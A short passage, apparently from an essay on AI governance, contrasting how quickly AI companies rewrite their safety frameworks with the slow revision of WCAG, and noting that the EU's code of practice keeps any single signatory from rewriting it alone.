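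So far, AI companies have mostly kept their frameworks up to date by rewriting them. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, while W3C took almost ten years to get from WCAG 2.0 to 2.1. But companies can drop inconvenient tests as quickly as they replace outdated ones. The EU's code of practice limits that freedom because no signatory can rewrite it alone, although the code will need updating much more often than WCAG did.
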